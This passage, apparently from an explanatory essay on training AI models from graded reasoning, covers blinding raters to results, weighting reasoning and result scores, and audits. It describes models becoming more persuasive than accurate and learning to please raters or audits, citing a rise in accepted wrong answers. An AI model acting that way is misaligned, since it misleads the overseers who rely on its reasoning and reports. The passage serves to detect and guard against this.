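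A developer who trains on blinded grades of private traces gives up much of this protection, because even an unbiased rater puts pressure on the model to write what raters like. One compromise is to grade only the explanation in the visible answer, which the model writes for readers anyway, and leave the private trace ungraded. Another is to grade private traces only for testing, such as comparing two versions of a model. This preserves the protection only if the developer doesn't repeatedly choose the version with the best-looking traces, since that would reintroduce the same pressure more slowly.

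### Using results after the grade

A developer can hide the result from the rater and still use it. With separate scores for the reasoning and the result, as in the protocol for the four solutions, the developer decides how much each should count. In the illustration where A is 1 and B is 4, combining the scores at the best weight reduces the error from 1 to 0.8. Where A and B are both 4, it reduces the error from 4 to 2. Because a formula sets the weight, the rater doesn't have to resist the result's influence.

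The developer still needs some traces of known quality to choose that weight. Counting results also brings back some reward for solutions like the lucky cancellation. A developer who cares mainly about sound methods may prefer a lower weight than the one that best predicts overall quality.

A rater who learns that an answer is wrong may go back and find a mistake they missed. Hiding the result removes this prompt, and adding a separate score for the result to the reasoning grade won't locate the mistake. Raters can still take this second look if they see the result after locking in their first grade. But they will search harder when the answer is wrong, so they will more often miss faulty steps that lead to right answers. To correct for this, the developer can send a random sample of traces with right answers back for the same careful check.

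Audits can show whether training has made the model more persuasive instead of more accurate. The developer sets aside a random sample of traces, collects blinded grades for them, and compares the grades with results that are expensive or slow to obtain. It is a warning sign if approval rises during training but accuracy doesn't, or if raters accept a growing share of the wrong answers.

An audit does not need a large sample to detect a change as big as the one Wen and colleagues measured. With general preferences as the reward, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. A developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, by a standard calculation, with 65 wrong answers from before training and 65 from after. About half of the answers in that experiment were wrong, so auditing about 130 answers at each stage would be enough. Smaller changes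 need much larger samples, and a model that is rarely wrong provides few errors to examine.

The audit should stay separate from the training reward, or the model may learn to do well on the audited results just as it learned to please the raters. Raters can still see audit results once their grades are final, so that they learn which kinds of reasoning tend to fail.

None of this works directly for questions whose answers nobody will learn in time. A developer can mix in similar questions with known answers and audit those, but the comparison is fair only if neither the raters nor the model can tell which ones they are. Even then, the questions with known answers are likely to be easier, because somebody has managed to answer them.
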